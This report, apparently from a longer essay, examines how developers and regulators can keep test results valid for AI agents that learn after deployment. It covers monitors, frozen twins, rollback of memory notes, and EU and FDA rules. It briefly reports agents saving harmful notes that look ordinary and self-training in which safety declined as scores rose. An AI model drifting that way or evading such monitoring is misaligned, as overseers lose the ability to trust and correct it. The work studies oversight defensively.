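In Levy and colleagues' tests on OLMo-3-7B-Think, removing the reasoning text substantially hurt only one of the two kinds of forecast. The correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32 for repeated answers, but only from 0.72 to 0.71 for the effect of removing part of the question. The reasoning text therefore mattered less than they suggest when they write that removing it substantially hurt both.

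The forecasters also transferred poorly to new material. When the researchers trained one on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, the correlation for repeated answers was 0.24, 0.01 or 0.12, depending on which set was held out. Up to 600 further training steps on the new set raised these figures to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19. Accuracy could drop similarly when a customer starts using an agent for a new kind of work.

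Forecasting months of use would be harder still. Levy and colleagues predicted how a fixed model would answer a question it had just seen, or a shortened version of it. A monitor for an agent with memory would also have to predict what the agent will write and how its users will react. Producing the training data would also take far more computation. Simulating ten possible continuations to estimate how one copy will behave 50 sessions from now takes 500 sessions, so a thousand such training examples would take half a million. Cursor retrains Composer about every five hours, so Composer's weights would change before a forecaster that takes most of a day to train was ready.

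Even a rough forecast, however, could help a developer choose which copies to test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 copies have entered a bad state in which they fail 10% of tasks. Giving a bad copy 29 tasks has a 95% chance of exposing it, but testing every copy this way takes 29,000 tasks. If 40 of the 50 bad copies were among the 100 that a monitor ranked riskiest, testing only those 100 would take 2,900 tasks and expose about 38 bad copies.

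### Testing an agent again

Repeated tests are informative only if the scores mean the same thing each time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers used a nine-part checklist to score 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about one every two weeks.

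After correcting for a difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that Zara's performance had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. The raw scores showed almost no trend because a second reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. Zhang and Esposito could separate this difference from the change in Zara's performance only because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. They recommend the same overlap when language models act as judges, since a new version of the judge amounts to a new reviewer.

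A single average can also hide a serious problem. While the checklist score improved, the share of interviews with a critical failure, such as sound and picture being badly out of sync, rose from 2.8% to 6.3% and then fell to 2.5%. On a test version of Zara, reviewers noticed something the checklist didn't cover, and their overall rating dropped from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist score hardly changed.

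Zara's performance also changed when the firm's records showed no new release. The largest step, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the previous release. Zhang and Esposito could not determine whether the cause was an unrecorded change of settings, an update by the model's supplier or a different mix of candidates. The case is evidence that a deployed agent can change without a new version number, but nothing in their data links the step to feedback from Zara's own outputs.

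They estimated how long a test result stays useful from the size of this unexplained movement. If P is the variance of the estimate just after a test, and q is the variance that unexplained movement adds each week, then after s weeks the variance is

P + qs.

Here q was about 0.0074 and P about 0.003. The largest change at any release was 0.20 standard deviations, and the uncertainty reaches that size after about five weeks ((0.20² − 0.003)/0.0074). After that, the firm could no longer tell from its old results whether a change that large had occurred. But the 95% interval for this estimate runs from one week to 21, and most of the unexplained movement came in one jump. Five weeks is therefore a rough guide to how often to test Zara, and other agents will need their own estimates.

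Regular sampling would have caught the problem in the earlier example of agents that tip into a bad state. After 50 sessions without recovery, 22% of copies have tipped, and each of these fails in one session out of ten. A sample of 300 sessions from different customers would therefore contain about seven failures. There were none at release, so a tester would see that something had changed. The sample would not identify most of the tipped copies, though, because most of their sessions don't fail.

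*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests keeping a frozen twin, a copy with the model, settings and memory that testers approved. Testers would periodically give the twin a sample of the deployed agent's inputs and compare how the two behave. Because both receive the same inputs, a change in the mix of users can't explain a difference between them. But an agent that has learned to use pnpm, for example, should behave differently from its twin, so testers still have to judge whether each change is an improvement.

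The paper recommends finding the cause of a difference by changing individual memories while keeping everything else the same. This works best if the software records each memory's source when the agent saves it, which few deployed systems do.

### Limiting what an agent can learn

A developer can also try to keep an agent close to the states that testers examined. One way is to approve each update before it takes effect, as Cursor does with Composer. Every released version has then been tested, but each update is delayed and needs its own round of tests.

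One round of tests covers everyone who uses the new version of Composer, but each private note needs its own tests. If 1,000 customers' agents each write a note after every session, and each note needs 100 test tasks, then one session per customer requires 100,000 test tasks. Having someone read the notes would take less work, but harmful notes often look ordinary.

Gated adaptation can also mean permanently stopping the agent's learning after a fixed number of sessions. If testers have examined many 50-session histories, stopping at session 50 ensures that no deployed copy learns from a longer history than those they examined. However, the agent then can't adapt when its user's needs change, and any bad note it has already saved stays in use.

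Rolling back an agent restores an earlier saved state. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that pause learning or roll it back when a monitor detects that a copy has become unpredictable. Unlike an ordinary conversation reset, a rollback can remove notes stored after a chosen date while keeping earlier ones. It can return the agent to a tested state, but the agent loses everything useful it has learned since then.

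Rollback works only if the saved state is older than the problem. In the tipping example, a copy with a bad note fails in 10% of its sessions, so it has a 12% chance of completing 20 sessions before its first failure. In that case, a backup from 20 sessions before the failure would still contain the note. The agent may also have passed the bad information to other agents, or acted on it in ways that restoring its memory can't undo.

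The table compares these measures in the tipping example, where each session has a 0.5% chance of producing a bad note and copies do not recover by themselves. The last row assumes that someone notices every failure and always has a clean backup.

| Limit | Copies in the bad state after 200 sessions | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% |
| Approval that blocks 90% of bad notes | 10% | 100% |
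| No learning after session 50 | 22% | 22% |
| Return to the released state every 50 sessions | 11% on average | 11% on average |
| Rollback after every failure | 5% | 5% |

Approval alone only delays the problem, because a few bad notes get through and nothing removes them. Rollback alone works better, but about 0.5% of sessions still fail, which is above the 0.3% limit that the release test appeared to establish. Using both lowers the long-run failure rate to about 0.05%. In this example, a developer needs to make bad notes rarer and also remove the ones that get through.

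The military testing paper also describes freezing the parts of an agent that act and letting only its memory change. Tests of the frozen parts then remain valid. But the experiments with notes show that a fixed model can act very differently when its memory changes, so this approach doesn't keep tests of the whole agent valid.

### The case for continued learning

An agent's environment keeps changing after the agent is frozen. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed systems should keep learning whenever their surroundings are too complex for any fixed policy to be optimal and they continue to receive a reliable measure of success. Without continued learning, performance declines until someone notices and retrains the system, and then starts to decline again.

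The ride-hailing company Lyft has a feedback loop in how it matches drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver to another part of the city, which changes the matches available later. In 2021 Lyft introduced a system that updates itself from the results of these matches. It brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue per year and shortened passengers' waits. Cursor's Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, was similarly trained on the results of its own suggestions. It then made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

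In reply to the safety objection, Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed system is not a safe alternative, because it either gets worse as the world changes or depends on people to step in. This is a fair criticism of relying on a release test indefinitely, since inputs can change even if the agent's state does not.

But the results from Lyft and Cursor mostly measure what the systems learned to improve, such as completed rides and accepted suggestions, and don't show that other behaviour stayed safe. In the self-training experiments, safety declined as scores rose, and at one stage Composer's training encouraged invalid tool calls. Behdin and colleagues accept that their argument requires a trustworthy measure of success.

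Their practical advice is also more cautious than their thesis. They recommend monitoring safety continuously and keeping a fallback policy in case the system behaves unexpectedly. Before using its system everywhere, Lyft compared the old and new versions by repeatedly switching between them in live operation. A system can therefore keep learning while its updates still go through approval, at least when many users share the same version. This is harder for agents that learn privately from each user.

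### The rules in Europe and the United States

These measures are mostly voluntary so far, but the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions feedback loops. Paragraph 4 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing ...". They must also take suitable measures against any such loops that remain. Another paragraph requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

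The Act's high-risk category includes many AI systems used in recruitment, education and other sensitive areas, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An agent that evaluates job applicants would normally be included, but a general coding assistant usually would not. The Article also leaves unclear whether an agent's output is "biased" if the agent has only become careless. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Article's robustness provisions and difficulties in putting them into practice.

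The Act also requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count. A provider can therefore get approval for a range of future changes along with the original system.

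The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028.

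Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If an agent learns by accumulating notes, its provider could argue that the agent remains exempt however much its behaviour changes, because its design has stayed the same. The amendment also drops a planned binding template for monitoring after release. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

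In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Under FDA guidance first finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

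For example, a plan might let the maker of a tumour-detection device retrain it on images from new scanners. Each new version would have to find at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test images, without raising more false alarms. The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one device to another.

Such a plan extends the original approval to a set of future versions, provided each passes the agreed tests. This would suit a system like Composer, but a plan for an agent's memory is harder to write because nobody can list in advance all the notes the agent might make.

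### Do an agent's notes count as a change to the system?

One could argue that the notes an agent saves after release don't require a new assessment. The model and software are still the ones the developer released, and the notes are data, like the entries in a customer database. If every stored fact required a new assessment, no one could operate an assistant with memory.

But the AI Act regulates systems as well as models, and its definition of an AI system includes systems that can adapt after deployment. An agent's notes are part of the system, and they change its answers to the same request. They also closely fit Article 15's description of a feedback loop, since the agent's output becomes its later input. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it's unclear whether Article 15 covers an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory.

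Even if writing notes counts as learning, whether a note is a substantial modification depends more on its effect than on the fact that the agent wrote it. Most notes would not qualify. A note about which installer a team prefers, for example, has no effect on compliance. But if an interviewing agent writes that candidates who pause before answering tend to perform badly, it might then mark down people with a speech impairment, which could affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

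The FDA's approach suggests reading Article 43(4) strictly, so that a provider has to specify the changes and how it will test them. If the provider only had to state in its documentation that the agent will save notes, the article would exempt almost anything the agent could learn.

A plan for memory could set limits on behaviour without listing every note. It might allow an agent to store facts and preferences but not general permissions. The provider would regularly test a sample of copies, with their memories in place, against fresh instances. If no copy acted unsafely in 150 independent tasks, the provider could say with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe behaviour was below 2%. A worse result would trigger a rollback and a new assessment. No regulator has adopted such a rule for agents' notes, but it would address the weakness of procedures that require new tests only when the version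 number changes.

The military testing paper similarly proposes that a change in behaviour should be able to trigger a new approval, even if the software is the same. It also recommends giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person or body responsible for any remaining uncertainty. Officials would then have to keep renewing the decision to use an agent.

How much evidence to require could depend on how people use the agent. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that a tool for an isolated task needs less long-term evidence than a personal adviser that remembers its users. They draw on research into social media, where a feed of individually acceptable posts can narrow what a person sees. For AI agents, they recommend testing whole histories with the memory settings and instructions that customers will have. Developers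 should report which settings they tested and how long they followed users.

They also warn against drawing conclusions about real people from simulated users, or inferring causes from patterns of use. They cite a four-week chatbot trial in which people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of use at random, so unhappy people may have used it more.

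Monitoring whole histories raises privacy concerns, because an agent's memory may contain a user's health problems, family conflicts or company secrets. Li and colleagues therefore recommend collecting as little as possible, obtaining consent and limiting how long developers keep the data. A developer could follow this advice by running the tests inside the customer's system and receiving only the scores, but it would then be harder to find out which note caused a failure.
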